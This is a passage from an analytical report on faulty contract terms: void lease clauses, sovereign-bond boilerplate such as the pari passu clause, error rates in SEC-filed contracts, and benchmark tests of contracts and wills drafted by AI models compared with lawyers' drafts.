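In the second experiment, perhaps the most troubling, Furth-Matzkin doubled participants' pay if they correctly answered whether the landlord had to pay for the repair, and let them use any source. People who had read the void clause were much less likely to search the web than people with a silent lease. Even when they did search, only 52% concluded that the landlord was liable, compared with 87% of the searchers whose lease accepted liability. The difference is large, although the groups are small. Telling people the law plainly worked far better than leaving them to look it up.

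A lease that left out the rule also made more tenants ready to pay than a lease that stated the law correctly. The increase was between half and two thirds as large as the one the void clause produced. Deleting an invalid disclaimer without stating the correct rule therefore removes only part of the problem, because some tenants will still assume they must bear the loss.

The participants only said what they would do about an imaginary television, and they had to read the lease, whereas some real tenants never read theirs. Real losses can be much larger, which would push more people to seek advice, but a tenant who knows the law may still give way to avoid souring relations with the landlord. Furth-Matzkin acknowledges both points. Even so, an unenforceable term can cost a tenant money when nobody challenges it in court.

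### Reading with an AI assistant

An AI assistant might solve both problems by shortening the text before people sign and explaining the law afterwards, but the direct evidence is thin and mixed. *TermSight* (Huang, August and Sundaram, 2025) tests a tool of the same name that places one-sentence summaries beside the original terms and colours them according to whether they favour the company or the user. Twenty people read the terms of two real services for ten minutes each, one with TermSight and one on a plain web page. Nineteen preferred TermSight, and the group rated reading as easier and their understanding as better with it. However, they answered an average of 2.00 out of six questions about the terms correctly with TermSight and 2.15 without it. They recalled slightly more facts with TermSight, but the difference was not significant. A study of 20 people could easily miss a modest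 gain, though probably not a large one. If the result holds up, such tools may make people more confident without making them better informed.

By contrast, in *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026), people who made choices about online services with an AI assistant scored significantly higher on questions about data collection, sharing and retention than people without one, and took about as long. The results most likely differ because of the questions. Privacy policies cover a few predictable topics that an assistant can put in front of the user, whereas Huang and colleagues wrote questions that required the original text and chose terms spread over ten or more separate policies. In *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2025), 22 people tried a browser extension that assesses privacy policies and answers questions in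 a chat, but this was a qualitative study of how usable and understandable the tool was, so it can't settle the disagreement.

All three studies gave people the tool, so they can't show how many would use one unprompted. A survey by the British legal charity JUSTICE provides some evidence on what people do once a dispute has begun. JUSTICE surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. According to its report, *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. Housing disputes were among the common subjects. Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone.

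A chatbot's answer to a tenant depends on the question. Denver7's local news item *Confused about those terms of service agreements?* passes on a professor's suggested prompt, which asks ChatGPT to summarise the most concerning parts of an agreement and say what a friend should watch out for. Given a lease with a void disclaimer, a chatbot might answer that the tenant bears the cost of water damage, which summarises the lease accurately but misstates the tenant's rights. In Furth-Matzkin's third experiment, an accurate account of the law is what helped. To get one, a tenant would have to ask whether the clause is valid in Massachusetts, and the chatbot would have to answer correctly.

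### What carries over to AI-drafted terms

Nearly all of this evidence concerns text that people wrote, and most of it predates chatbots, but the findings on readers should still hold. People skip terms because they are long, look familiar and can't be negotiated, and that doesn't change when a language model drafts them. Tenants who believe that whatever is in the lease must be valid have no reason to treat a lease from ChatGPT differently.

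One reason consumers don't read terms is their belief that all agreements say the same thing. That is a fair rule of thumb while companies copy from each other, but it could become less accurate if models tailor the terms to each customer. People may also miss later changes, since users probably don't read updated terms either, according to *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026). When Facebook changed its terms to keep its licence over content that users had deleted, hardly anyone noticed until a consumer blog publicised the change. More than 38,000 users then joined a protest group.

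The 98% figure measures how rarely people report a fault, not how common faults are, because the researchers put the planted clauses in every copy of the NameDrop terms. The 73% figure does measure how common faults are, but only in one group of Boston leases that people wrote. A language model might do better than those landlords, since many of them may not have known the law and the model was trained on a good deal of it. It might also do worse, because void clauses that are common in leases will also be common in its training text. Only tests of what models write can show which effect is larger.

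## How faults spread in contracts written by lawyers

Ignorance of the law may explain some of the void clauses in the Boston leases, but not the faults in sovereign bonds, the contracts under which governments borrow from international investors. A single bond can raise a billion dollars or more, and highly paid lawyers represent both the government and the investment banks that sell the bond. Investors want bonds they can resell easily, so each bond's terms have to closely resemble those of the others. The legal scholars Robert Scott, Stephen Choi and Mitu Gulati have spent more than a decade reading these contracts and interviewing the people who write them. Their work has made sovereign bonds the best-studied case of faulty boilerplate drafted by experts.

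### The pari passu clause

Pari passu is Latin for "on an equal footing". In its oldest form, the pari passu clause promises that a country's bonds will rank equally with its other unsecured foreign debt. The promise makes sense for a company, because a bankrupt company's assets are divided proportionally among creditors of equal rank. A country can't go into liquidation, so it is unclear what equal ranking would mean. Sovereign bonds have nevertheless included the clause for more than a century, and by the 1990s practitioners considered it harmless, though hardly any could explain it.

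When a country can't pay its debts, it usually offers creditors new bonds worth less than the old ones. Suppose holders of 90% of the debt accept and the rest, known as holdouts, refuse and sue for the full amount. The holdouts may win in court and still collect nothing, since most of a country's property is at home and out of reach. Under the usual reading of the clause, the country can meanwhile pay the new bonds on schedule. The holdouts' lawyers argued that equal ranking required the country to pay the holdouts a proportionate share whenever it paid the new bonds. If so, paying only the new bonds is a breach, and a court can block those payments until the holdouts get their share.

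A Brussels court accepted a version of this argument in 2000. Holdouts then used it against Argentina, and in December 2011 a federal court in New York agreed with them. Its injunctions stopped Argentina from paying the creditors who had compromised unless it also paid those who had not. An appeals court upheld the decision, and the holdouts eventually won a settlement of billions of dollars.

Argentina's clause said that the bonds ranked equally "in right of payment", and the courts attached weight to the extra words. Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017), in *Variation in Boilerplate*, tested whether lawyers had meant anything by such differences in wording. Four versions of the clause were in use. One promised equal ranking, another equal ranking in payment, and a third explicitly promised proportionate payment. The fourth added an exception for mandatory law, which might let a country escape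 the promise by passing a statute. If lawyers had chosen the versions deliberately, they should have kept them after the ruling, or reworded them to restore the distinctions they wanted. Choi and colleagues followed 691 bond offerings by 90 issuers from 2011 to 2016 and found that the market reacted slowly, then replaced the variations with a single version based on the oldest. They concluded that the differences were closer to random mutation than to design. The New York judge said in December 2016 that his ruling had also rested on Argentina's misconduct towards its creditors, so the wording may have mattered less than lawyers feared.

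Smith and Warner expected harmful clauses to die out once they caused losses. Here the loss was enormous, and everyone in the market knew which clause had caused it. Yet *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (Choi et al., 2017) dates the first meaningful revisions to late 2014, three years after the New York ruling and 14 after the one in Brussels. Governments issued trillions of dollars of bonds with the uncorrected wording in the period after the New York ruling alone.

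A lawyer who changed the clause when others did not risked making investors suspicious of a bond that looked different. Lawyers said in interviews that they would happily have billed for the extra work, but that neither side's clients would allow it. The officials who borrow the money have often left office before any default, and underwriters hold the bonds only briefly. In *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, Gulati and Scott put more of the blame on large law firms and their need to keep up a high volume of deals. The wording changed when leading parties in the market agreed on a new standard text. Choi, Scott and Gulati (2019) found in *Revising Boilerplate* that clauses in company transactions also change widely only after an industry-wide event signals that other lawyers will change theirs.

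Even then, the lawyers kept the clause and added a sentence saying that it doesn't require proportionate payments. A creditor who receives nothing could still claim a breach.

### A contract in three and a half minutes

In June 2007, between the Brussels and New York rulings, a senior law-firm partner described to Gulati and Scott how the firm produced these contracts. The firm had spent heavily on a computer program that generated a standard contract once a junior lawyer entered the type of bond, the type of issuer and which side the firm represented. This took three and a half minutes. The partner called it "the future of contracting in these markets" and said that a firm could not pay much attention to minute details and stay competitive.

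Automated boilerplate is at least 15 years older than ChatGPT, and so is the practice of producing contracts faster than anyone could read them. Jotwell's review of the book also notes the benefits: clients like predictable documents, and complex systems depend on them. But software that fills in a template also copies its faults, and at that time the pari passu clause was in practically every sovereign bond.

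### Seventeen faulty clauses

To find out whether pari passu was an isolated case, Scott, Choi and Gulati followed the debt crises of the next decade, including those in Greece, Ukraine, Zambia and Sri Lanka. They collected clauses with unusual wording that one side had used as leverage in negotiations. *Contractual Landmines* (2024) lists 17. They then searched for these clauses in 100 randomly chosen foreign-currency bonds issued between 2020 and June 2022. Every bond contract had at least one, and the average was nine. They also sent the list to 31 senior lawyers and asked how such clauses arise and why they persist. The lawyers knew of others, which brought the total to more than forty.

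*Contractual Landmines* sorts the 17 clauses by origin and compares the recent contracts with 75 from 1990–95, when the modern market began. Adding up the share of contracts that contain each clause gives the averages below.

| Origin of the fault | Clauses on the list | Average per contract, 1990–95 | Average per contract, 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdovers from corporate deals | 3 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
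| Changes favouring the issuer | 8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Periodic errors | 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Innovation errors | 3 | None (the clauses are newer) | At least 1.9 |

Excluding innovation errors, the average number of these faults per contract rose from 5.6 to 6.8 in about 30 years. The increase came from clauses that help the borrowing government, while ordinary slips became rarer.

Lawyers carried some clauses that suit companies into the first modern sovereign bonds without much thought. One is the negative pledge, a promise not to give another lender collateral without securing the bonds equally. It is hard to say what this promise means when the collateral is something foreign creditors can't seize, such as a toll road inside the country. The share of contracts with this clause rose from 76% to 85%, and the share with a pari passu clause rose from 99% to 100%.

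The second group is wording that turns a firm obligation into a vague one, usually in the government's favour. The share of contracts in which the issuer can correct "manifest errors" on its own judgement rose from 20% to 67%. The share in which valid authorisation of the bond depends on the country's own law rose from 8% to 34%. Richer countries, which are less likely to default, averaged 1.6 such clauses, and poorer countries averaged 3.0. *Contractual Landmines* calls these clauses "subversive accretions" and attributes most of them to deliberate drafting. However, the group also includes accidental wording that favours the government and that its lawyers may have left alone.

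Periodic errors are slips that appear, get corrected and appear again. All three on the list involve forgetting to define which debts a clause covers. This error fell from 31% to 3% in the negative pledge and from 26% to 11% in the cross-default clause, but only from 48% to 42% in the pari passu clause. The pari passu rate may have stayed high because lawyers introduced this error while repairing another fault, as happened in Mexico's bonds. By 2015 Mexico had added the new sentence ruling out proportionate payments, but the same edit dropped a reference to the definition of the debts covered, even though both law firms had worked on Mexico's bonds since 1995.

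Innovation errors occur when lawyers write a new clause before anyone has settled on good wording. In the early 2000s, bonds began to let a large majority of creditors accept a deal for everyone. A related clause lets a majority cancel a minority's demand for immediate repayment. Uruguay's version says the majority can do so if the default has been "cured, remedied or waived". A country that is negotiating because it has run out of money can't cure the default, and it is unclear whose waiver counts, so a few holdouts could argue that the majority has no power to stop them. This fault appears in 86% of the recent contracts. Italy used similar wording in 2005 and 2010 but had removed it by 2019. These errors may therefore become less common as a clause ages, but there is no early sample to show a general trend.

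*Contractual Landmines* explains the pattern by dividing the lawyers into two groups. Most only issue new bonds. A few experts also handle defaults, so they know how each clause can go wrong. The experts who work for governments remove errors that could hurt their clients but have no reason to remove errors that help them. One veteran described pointing out a serious error to a young lawyer on the other side, who was too frightened to change the firm's standard form. The veteran decided the warning was enough and left the error in.

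### One deliberate fault and one accidental one

Most bonds allow someone to correct trivial mistakes, such as misprints, without a bondholder vote. Usually the government needs the agreement of a trustee, who is supposed to act for the bondholders. Zambia's 2012 bond instead allowed the government and the agent that handles its payments to make corrections. It also allowed any other change that was, "in the sole opinion of the Issuer" (the government), not materially prejudicial to the bondholders.

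Suppose Zambia wants to cut the interest rate on a bond from 5% to 3%. That would normally need the consent of, say, 75% of the bondholders, but only 60% agree. Zambia could announce that payments it can afford are better for bondholders than a default, conclude that the cut is not materially prejudicial, and amend the bond anyway. The other 40% would have to persuade a court that the clause can't mean this. They might well win, but the case would take time and money, and the government could use the delay to press for a settlement. The wording is too specific to be a typing error. *Contractual Landmines* argues that someone on the government's side changed the standard text and the underwriters did not consider what the change meant.

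Ukraine's bonds fit this account. From 2002 to 2014 the trustee judged whether a change to the bonds would harm bondholders, but by 2018 the government alone did. Russia had invaded in the meantime, which made a default more likely. The timing suggests a motive but doesn't establish one, because Ukraine had also changed its underwriters and their lawyers.

Some cross-default clauses contain an accidental fault. These clauses let a country's bondholders demand their money back if the country defaults on some other debt. Because they serve as an early warning, lawyers normally limit them to debts whose non-payment would signal a crisis, such as foreign-currency bonds that trade on an exchange and run for more than a year. In about one contract in nine, the definition that sets this limit is missing, so the clause covers all the country's unsecured or public debt.

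If a city withholds a firefighter's pay during a disciplinary dispute, the unpaid salary arguably counts as public debt. If the dispute outlasts the period the bond allows, often 30 days, a default occurs. Holders of 25% of the bonds can then typically demand immediate repayment, and similar clauses in the country's other bonds may allow further demands. Neither the government nor most bondholders would want a pay dispute to start a debt crisis. The fault would mainly help a fund that wants to disrupt a restructuring, and no such fund takes part in the drafting. *Contractual Landmines* therefore treats it as a mistake rather than a term the parties bargained for.

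### What investors found in Russia's bonds

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in early 2022, its bonds traded at or above face value, so investors had little reason to study the terms. Sanctions then made default almost certain. *Contractual Howlers* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2023) describes seven gaps that became important only then. Several recent bonds allowed Russia to pay in rubles if it could not pay in dollars or other major currencies for reasons "beyond its control", but did not say what those reasons were. Older bonds had no such provision, but another clause treated payment in a different currency as valid to the extent that the recipient could use it to buy dollars. Russia could arguably pay rubles into an account in Moscow, convert them and leave the dollars frozen there.

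Other gaps affected the creditors' votes. Changing the payment terms nominally took 75% of the bondholders, but at a meeting it took only 75% of those present. A meeting was valid if half the bondholders attended, so 37.5% could decide. If too few came, a second meeting needed only a quarter of them, so 18.75% could decide. Russia could choose the place, and Western investors might not want to attend a meeting in Moscow. It could also issue more of the same bond to friendly buyers, who could then vote. One 2018 bond listed several events of default but attached consequences to only one, a breach of the pari passu promise.

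According to Scott and colleagues, Russia's bonds have about 16 such faults and the average sovereign bond has about nine. But seven of the 16 are the newly found gaps, which were not among the 17 clauses that the three scholars had looked for in other countries' bonds. Without them, Russia has about nine, the same as the average. Its contracts may still be worse, but they also got an unusually close reading, and other countries' totals would probably rise if their bonds got the same attention.

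The drafting process may still have mattered. After the 2014 sanctions, Russia could no longer easily hire Western banks, so it used state-owned ones, and those banks instructed the lawyers who would normally protect investors. One expert attributed some of the clauses to this arrangement.

Another expert guessed that about 80% of such faults are inadvertent. Yet Scott and colleagues find that 70–80% of them favour the borrowing government, whereas random slips should favour each side about equally. Both figures could be right if government lawyers correct only the slips that hurt their client. One lawyer interviewed for *Contractual Landmines* had seen nothing worse than this selective correction, and doubted that anyone would insert a one-sided clause on purpose. Whether someone planted a clause or noticed it and kept quiet makes little difference to a reader of the finished contract.

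### When a vague clause is a reasonable bargain

Some of the lawyers denied that these clauses were faults. One recalled a deal in which a country's attorney general was unsure whether New York law could decide if the country had properly authorised the loan. The underwriters' lawyers insisted that investors would want New York law. The two sides agreed that New York law would govern everything except authorisation and execution. The clause was vague, but it let the deal go ahead.

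Economic theory supports this kind of compromise. Suppose agreeing on precise wording would cost $200,000 in fees and delay, and vague wording carries a 2% chance of a $5 million lawsuit. The lawsuit's expected cost is $100,000, so the parties are better off with the vague clause. Other lawyers added that countries repay mainly to protect their reputations, that defaults are rare, and that sensible judges would usually reach the right result. The last point is hard to accept after the Argentine case, although the lawyers considered it an anomaly.

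The argument is convincing for the deal in which the two sides struck the bargain, but it fails when the next country's lawyers copy the wording without having the same problem. The lawyer who defended the compromise had assumed that lawyers would grant the power in the manifest-error clause only in one or two special cases, and was "flabbergasted" to learn that the clause had spread to many countries' bonds. A reader can't tell from the contract whether its lawyers needed the clause or only copied it, because the wording is the same either way.

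If investors knew about the clauses, they could also demand a higher return for the risk, and nobody would be taken by surprise. *Contractual Landmines* reports a preliminary test suggesting that investors had not known. When the Financial Times published articles, co-written by one of the three scholars, on the clauses in distressed countries' bonds, prices moved significantly in every case. Panizza, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Obscure contract terms an inadvertent pricing experiment*, contrast the view that traders price such terms from the start with the view that they largely ignore them until default becomes likely.

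The number of faults in a contract also depends on judgement. The list includes pari passu even with the 2014 repair, because some doubt remains. It also includes a clause letting a government buy back its own bonds, which the law already permits, on the theory that a court might look for a hidden purpose. Without those two, the average falls from nine to about seven. One of the three scholars helped in some of the negotiations that supplied the list, so the test of whether anyone had used a clause as leverage was not wholly independent. The question put to the 31 lawyers started from the premise that they agreed the clauses were faulty. A sample of 100 contracts from one specialised market can't establish a rate for contracts in general.

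*Contract Hazards* (2025), by Choi, Gulati and Scott and reviewed in Law Gazette, extends the research to other markets and draws on more than 200 interviews. They found faults wherever lawyers use standardised terms, but the faults last longer in sovereign bonds and in loans to heavily indebted companies. Investors trade both, and unfamiliar wording makes a contract harder to resell. Lawyers find and repair faults more readily in company takeover agreements, which have no such resale market. According to a 2025 paper on corporate loans by Choi and others, summarised in Cato Institute's *Debt Contracts*, lenders have repeatedly lost out to other lenders through known loopholes that remain in the standard agreements. Ease of resale may therefore matter more than the skill of the lawyers or the size of the losses.

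### Errors in contracts filed with the US regulator

Spellbook's *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors* (2026) analysed 3,019 signed, ordinary commercial contracts that more than 500 companies had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, since 2005. It reports 3,661 drafting issues, with at least one in 60% of the contracts. Spellbook rated 94 of the issues high-risk, meaning that they substantially changed the contract's meaning to the detriment of at least one party. These appeared in about one contract in 40. One loan gave the borrowing limit as $1.56 million in words and $1.75 million in figures. Another contract had a provision sending every dispute to the Texas courts, immediately followed by one sending every dispute to arbitration.

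Spellbook found the errors with the AI contract-review software it sells. It says that it chose a conservative setting, counted only problems visible in the document itself, and left out references to attachments missing from the filing, so it calls the results a minimum. But it doesn't report the software's recall (the share of real faults it finds) or its false-alarm rate, and the true share of faulty contracts depends on both. If the software caught every faulty contract but also flagged 20% of the sound ones, the true share would be 50%. If it caught only 70% of the faulty contracts and flagged 10% of the sound ones, the true share would be 83%.

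The word "errors" in the title is also too strong for the method, which counts as an issue anything "a careful lawyer would want to review before signing", including typing errors and ambiguities. Carolino (2026) repeats the headline figure in *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors*, published in the trade magazine Canadian Lawyer, but also reports that many of the errors were minor. The individual examples are more persuasive than the percentage, because a reader can see at once that a loan with two different limits is wrong.

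Spellbook also argues that human review hasn't improved in 20 years, because the average number of issues per contract stayed close to one. The averages were 1.15 for 2005–09, 1.08 for 2010–14, 0.98 for 2015–19 and 1.29 for 2020–24, with fewer contracts in the early years. The 2020–24 average is not a clean measure of human drafting, because some of those contracts were written after ChatGPT's release and nobody knows how many a model helped to write.

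### Human faults as a baseline for AI

Lawyers sometimes reject language models on the ground that the models can't meet the profession's standards. The lu.is blog post *Lawyers, Humility, and LLMs* (2026) responds with the pari passu story, in which some of the world's best-paid lawyers did enormous deals using contract language they did not understand. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that a model would do better.

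Percentages alone are not enough to compare faults in lawyers' contracts with those in AI drafts, because each figure counts something different. Unenforceable terms appeared in 73% of the Boston leases, drafting issues in 60% of the company filings, and at least one of 17 listed clauses in all the sovereign bonds. A program that looks for inconsistencies would probably not flag Zambia's manifest-error clause, which is clear and contradicts nothing. The human figures also describe signed contracts, most of which lawyers on both sides had a chance to review before signing. A model's first draft is comparable only with a lawyer's first draft, which none of these studies measured.

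Because models tend to use common wording, the sovereign bonds also give a rough idea of how many faults a model might reproduce. In the recent sample, at least eight of the 17 faulty clauses appear in more than half of the bonds. If a model always used the most common version of each clause, it would avoid the cross-default error, which is rare, but reproduce those eight. Its contract would have almost as many faults as the average one written by lawyers.

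## Tests of clauses and documents written by AI

That prediction assumes that a model always writes the market's most common clause. Tests of what models write are a better guide. Drafting and editing need separate tests, because a model that can write a decent clause from scratch may still damage a sound one when asked to change a contract.

### Contract clauses from four small models

In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (September 2026), Narayanan and Singh had four lightweight models write contract clauses: GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Companies that draft in bulk might well choose models of this size. The test covered 22 types of clause, such as confidentiality, termination and waiver, and 34 ways in which a clause can fail, such as omitting an exception or conflicting with a regulation. Each prompt combined one clause type, one kind of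 failure and one of three settings: a contract between businesses, with a consumer or with a government. This gave 2,244 prompts per model.

A panel of three language models scored every clause on nine qualities, including legal soundness, completeness, clarity and allocation of risk. Scores ran from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or otherwise severely defective). The final rating was the worst of the nine scores, not their average:

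R(x) = max s_d(x), over all qualities d

Here s_d(x) is the score of clause x on quality d. A clause that scored 1 on eight qualities but 4 on completeness, because it lacked an essential exception, would be rated 4 under the formula. Its average would be 12 ÷ 9, or about 1.3, which looks almost perfect. An average would have rewarded the models for good presentation, because they did best on format, coherence and fit to the scenario.

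| Rating | All clauses | Between businesses | With consumers | With governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: production-ready | 23.9% | 21.0% | 19.0% | 31.9% |
| 2: generally safe | 16.8% | 17.8% | 15.4% | 17.4% |
| 3: ambiguous or risk-prone | 36.3% | 39.2% | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| 4: problematic or potentially unenforceable | 22.9% | 22.0% | 27.2% | 19.3% |

Only seven of nearly 9,000 clauses were rated 5. The model mattered more than the setting. GPT-5.4 Nano had the highest share of clauses that were ready to use (42.6%) and the lowest share rated 4 or 5 (12.8%). For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the shares were 9.3% and 27.9%.

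Consumer contracts had the highest share of problematic clauses. The models tended to put too much risk on the customer through broad disclaimers, weak remedies and rights for the company to change the service without the customer's agreement. One waiver clause read "User waives all legal claims permanently." The experiments with Massachusetts tenants suggest that consumers are also the least likely to read or doubt such a clause.

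One of the failures came from GPT-5.4 Nano, the best of the four. Under its clause, the provider's liability "shall not exceed fees paid under this agreement", with no exceptions for fraud, breach of confidentiality or infringement of intellectual property. If a customer paid $20,000 for a payroll service and lost $1 million because the provider leaked the bank details of the customer's employees, the customer could recover at most $20,000. The missing fraud exception can also hurt the provider, since a court may refuse to apply a cap that covers fraud.

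The sentence reads well because it is grammatical, complete and familiar from commercial contracts. Many sound contracts contain the same words followed by a list of exceptions, but a reader has to know the usual exceptions to notice that the list is missing. Some of the other failures are easier to spot. For example, Qwen 3.5 Flash wrote that disputes "shall be resolved appropriately between the parties", without naming a law, court or arbitrator.

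### Why these are not everyday failure rates

Narayanan and Singh designed the prompts to provoke failure. They paired every clause type with all 34 failure modes equally often, whereas a company asking for a routine confidentiality clause would run into few of them. The models also wrote each clause alone, so they could not put a carve-out elsewhere, as they might have in a full contract. The 22.9% is therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary request produces a problematic clause. But even if only 1% of clauses were problematic, about 20% of 22-clause contracts would contain at least one, assuming the faults were independent (1 − 0.99^22).

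The use of AI models as judges is a further difficulty. Each of the three judges scored the clause, then ranked the others' anonymised assessments, and the top-ranked assessment became the result. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was also among the models being tested. It still finished last, so any bias in its own favour didn't help it much. People reviewed about 10% of the results, but Narayanan and Singh leave it to future work to study how well reviewers agree.

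Taking the worst of nine scores also makes the result sensitive to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly gave a sound clause a 3 or worse on any one quality 5% of the time, and the mistakes were independent, 37% of sound clauses would be rated ambiguous or worse (1 − 0.95^9). But model judges can also be lenient about law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears public procurement disputes, and compared a model's marks with those of the human examining committee. The model marked every paper higher than the committee did. It gave 90 points to the best paper and 85 to a much worse one, and overlooked most of the legal and logical weaknesses the committee listed. These two errors push the clause ratings in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is larger.

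The study also didn't tie its clauses to any particular legal system, so the label "potentially unenforceable" can't be checked against a specific law. Some of its numbers are inconsistent. The text gives a total of 8,956 clauses, but the counts in the table add up to 8,869, a 1% gap that hardly matters. The discrepancy is larger for GPT-5.4 Nano's share of production-ready consumer clauses, which is given as 47.9%, although the other tables imply about 37%. Comparisons between settings and models are probably more reliable than any single percentage, because the same judges scored all of them.

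### AI and lawyers on the same drafting tasks

In 2025, LegalBenchmarks.ai, a group that tests legal AI tools, compared first drafts by lawyers and AI models, which the studies of signed contracts couldn't do. It used 30 tasks contributed by practising lawyers. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the group compared 13 AI products with in-house commercial lawyers who had an average of ten years' experience. A draft counted as reliable if it was factually accurate and legally adequate.

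The lawyers produced reliable drafts 56.7% of the time, and the AI tools averaged 57%. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3%, and the best lawyer reached 70%. On 30 tasks, 73.3% is 22 reliable drafts and 70% would be 21, so the best tool led by about one draft.

Much of the gap between the best tool and the average one could also be due to chance. If all 13 tools had the same true rate of 57% and every result were independent, chance alone would spread their scores from about 42% to about 72%. The actual range was 44% to 73.3%. Because every tool faced the same tasks, chance would spread the scores somewhat less than this, so some of the differences are probably real, but the ranking is a weak basis for choosing a product. The lawyers' average is uncertain too, because the test produced 450 drafts in all, which leaves only 30 to 60 by lawyers, depending on whether the two versions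 of ChatGPT count as one tool or two.

One task required a 10% penalty. Every AI tool got the figure right, but one lawyer wrote 9%. Another task required combining a template, a term sheet and emails, and reading the parties' details from a screenshot. Only the human lawyer got the company information completely right. LawSites also reports that lawyers were better at judging what the client wanted and at avoiding needless concessions to the other side.

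In high-risk tasks, legal AI tools attached explicit warnings to 83% of their drafts and general chatbots to 55%, while the lawyers attached none. One of these tasks involved a penalty clause that a New York court might not enforce. The researchers concluded that the lawyers had missed the risks entirely. They may have, but a lawyer asked only for a draft may not write comments on it, and in practice would raise such a point with the client separately. The warnings are useful either way, as long as the person who asked for the draft reads them.

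Label Studio, whose software the project used for grading, says that language models decided the clear-cut cases and people decided the disputed ones. If the models overlook legal weaknesses, some bad drafts may have passed without human review, which would favour the most polished-looking drafts. The tasks were of junior to medium difficulty, so the results don't cover the long, negotiated contracts in which lawyers' mistakes have persisted for decades.

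Other comparisons have had similar results on style. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) compared complaints that models and a human expert wrote for a client who had fallen ill after finding an insect in a restaurant drink. Evaluators rated Claude's drafts highly for structure, but preferred the expert's detail, such as witness testimony, medical records and a breakdown of the damages. The paper also cites a 2024 study of contracts by Giampieri, which found AI drafts formulaic and often faulty, because they were incomplete or included clauses that were redundant or didn't apply in the legal system concerned. Clauses from the wrong legal system are a particular risk because models learn from contracts written under many countries' laws.

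The quality of a model's help may also depend on who asks for it. *Artificial Incompetence?*, a paper by a law student, tested ChatGPT's advice to fictitious clients on the same standard commercial lease. ChatGPT recommended renegotiation less often to individuals than to companies and nonprofits, and suggested smaller changes to them. The advice could be defended because landlords are less likely to make concessions to individuals, but a tenant who doesn't ask for better terms is left with the landlord's form as written.

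Lawyers have little other evidence to help them choose a commercial product. In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha, Zhang and colleagues point out that little information exists on how the most widely marketed legal AI tools perform, and argue for public benchmarks. The LegalBenchmarks.ai test helps, but the products it compared, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from mid-2025 and are now more than a year old.

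### Wills

Most published tests of AI-drafted wills are informal. The Association of Lifetime Lawyers, a British body for lawyers who advise older people, had ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Microsoft Copilot write wills. Wright Hassall's *Why use lawyers to draft your Will?* reports that each produced a document that looked like a will and met the most basic requirements, but that the documents were confusing and inaccurately worded and reflected a poor grasp of the law and of the knock-on effects of key decisions. Kirsty Limacher, the association's legal consultant, says in Today's Wills and Probate's *72% of adults in their early 30s would trust AI* that she tried the chatbots herself.

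Neither account gives the number of wills, the prompts or any scores. If Limacher tried each chatbot once, three bad wills out of three wouldn't establish the failure rate, since chatbots that got 60% of wills wrong would produce that result about one time in five. The faults described are plausible, but the association's members and Wright Hassall, a law firm, earn money by writing wills, which is a reason to want to see the drafts.

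In the United States, Campbell Law Observer's *Just ask ChatGPT…* reports that in nearly every test of simple AI-written wills and trusts, the chatbot omitted key elements, overlooked critical provisions or structured the document badly. Its main example is a trust-based estate plan that ChatGPT drafted for WealthCounsel, which sells drafting software to estate-planning lawyers and is therefore a potential competitor. The plan used legal terminology and followed the instructions but contained significant gaps and errors.

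Seow's *Using Large Language Models to Transform Estate Planning* is the most systematic of these studies, though it did not collect finished wills. It tested how reliably five chatbots answered questions about succession and will-drafting for non-Muslims in Malaysia. ChatGPT 4.0 did best at every level of difficulty, ahead of ChatGPT 3.5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Microsoft Copilot. Developers have since replaced all of these versions. A chatbot that correctly answers a question about executors may also still write a will that leaves out a substitute executor.

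Most online will services, by contrast, rely on fixed templates and guided interviews. Speirs (2025) judges in *Code as Counselor* that these services spot simple issues, encourage consistent boilerplate and are better than a handwritten will or a static form. A user can finish in as little as twenty minutes. The services also exclude some cases. Quicken WillMaker, for example, doesn't cover conditional gifts or beneficiaries with special needs, and its publisher won't guarantee the validity of its wills in Louisiana, whose estate law derives from the Napoleonic code. The services tell customers with blended families or other complicated cases to see a lawyer.

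A general chatbot has no such fixed boundary. It may suggest a lawyer, but it will usually also write the clause. For someone with an unusual family, this could make it more helpful or more dangerous than a template, depending on how good the clause is, and the informal tests can't show which. Speirs doesn't test drafts either, but still recommends that most consumers avoid the online services, partly because the companies put most of the limits and disclaimers in long terms of service that customers rarely read.

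A convincing test would give lawyers wills written by chatbots, online services and other lawyers for the same set of families, without saying which was which. The reviewers would work out who inherits what under each will, since a will can look sound and still send money to the wrong person. In the earlier example, the sentence telling an executor to pay all debts from the residue would pass any check that looked only at form. Even a perfectly worded will may be invalid if two suitable witnesses don't sign it, and a chatbot can explain this step but can't supervise it as a solicitor can.

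### Privacy policies and online terms

Narayanan and Singh's study includes clauses used in an online service's terms and privacy policy, such as those on personal data, changes to the service and the use of customers' content to train a product. Some of the faulty privacy clauses gave no lawful basis for processing personal data, set weak limits on how long the company could keep it, or lacked safeguards for sending it abroad. One allowed the provider to process user data "as necessary" without stating a purpose. A training clause let the provider use submitted content "to improve services" without distinguishing ordinary analytics from training a model or selling the data.

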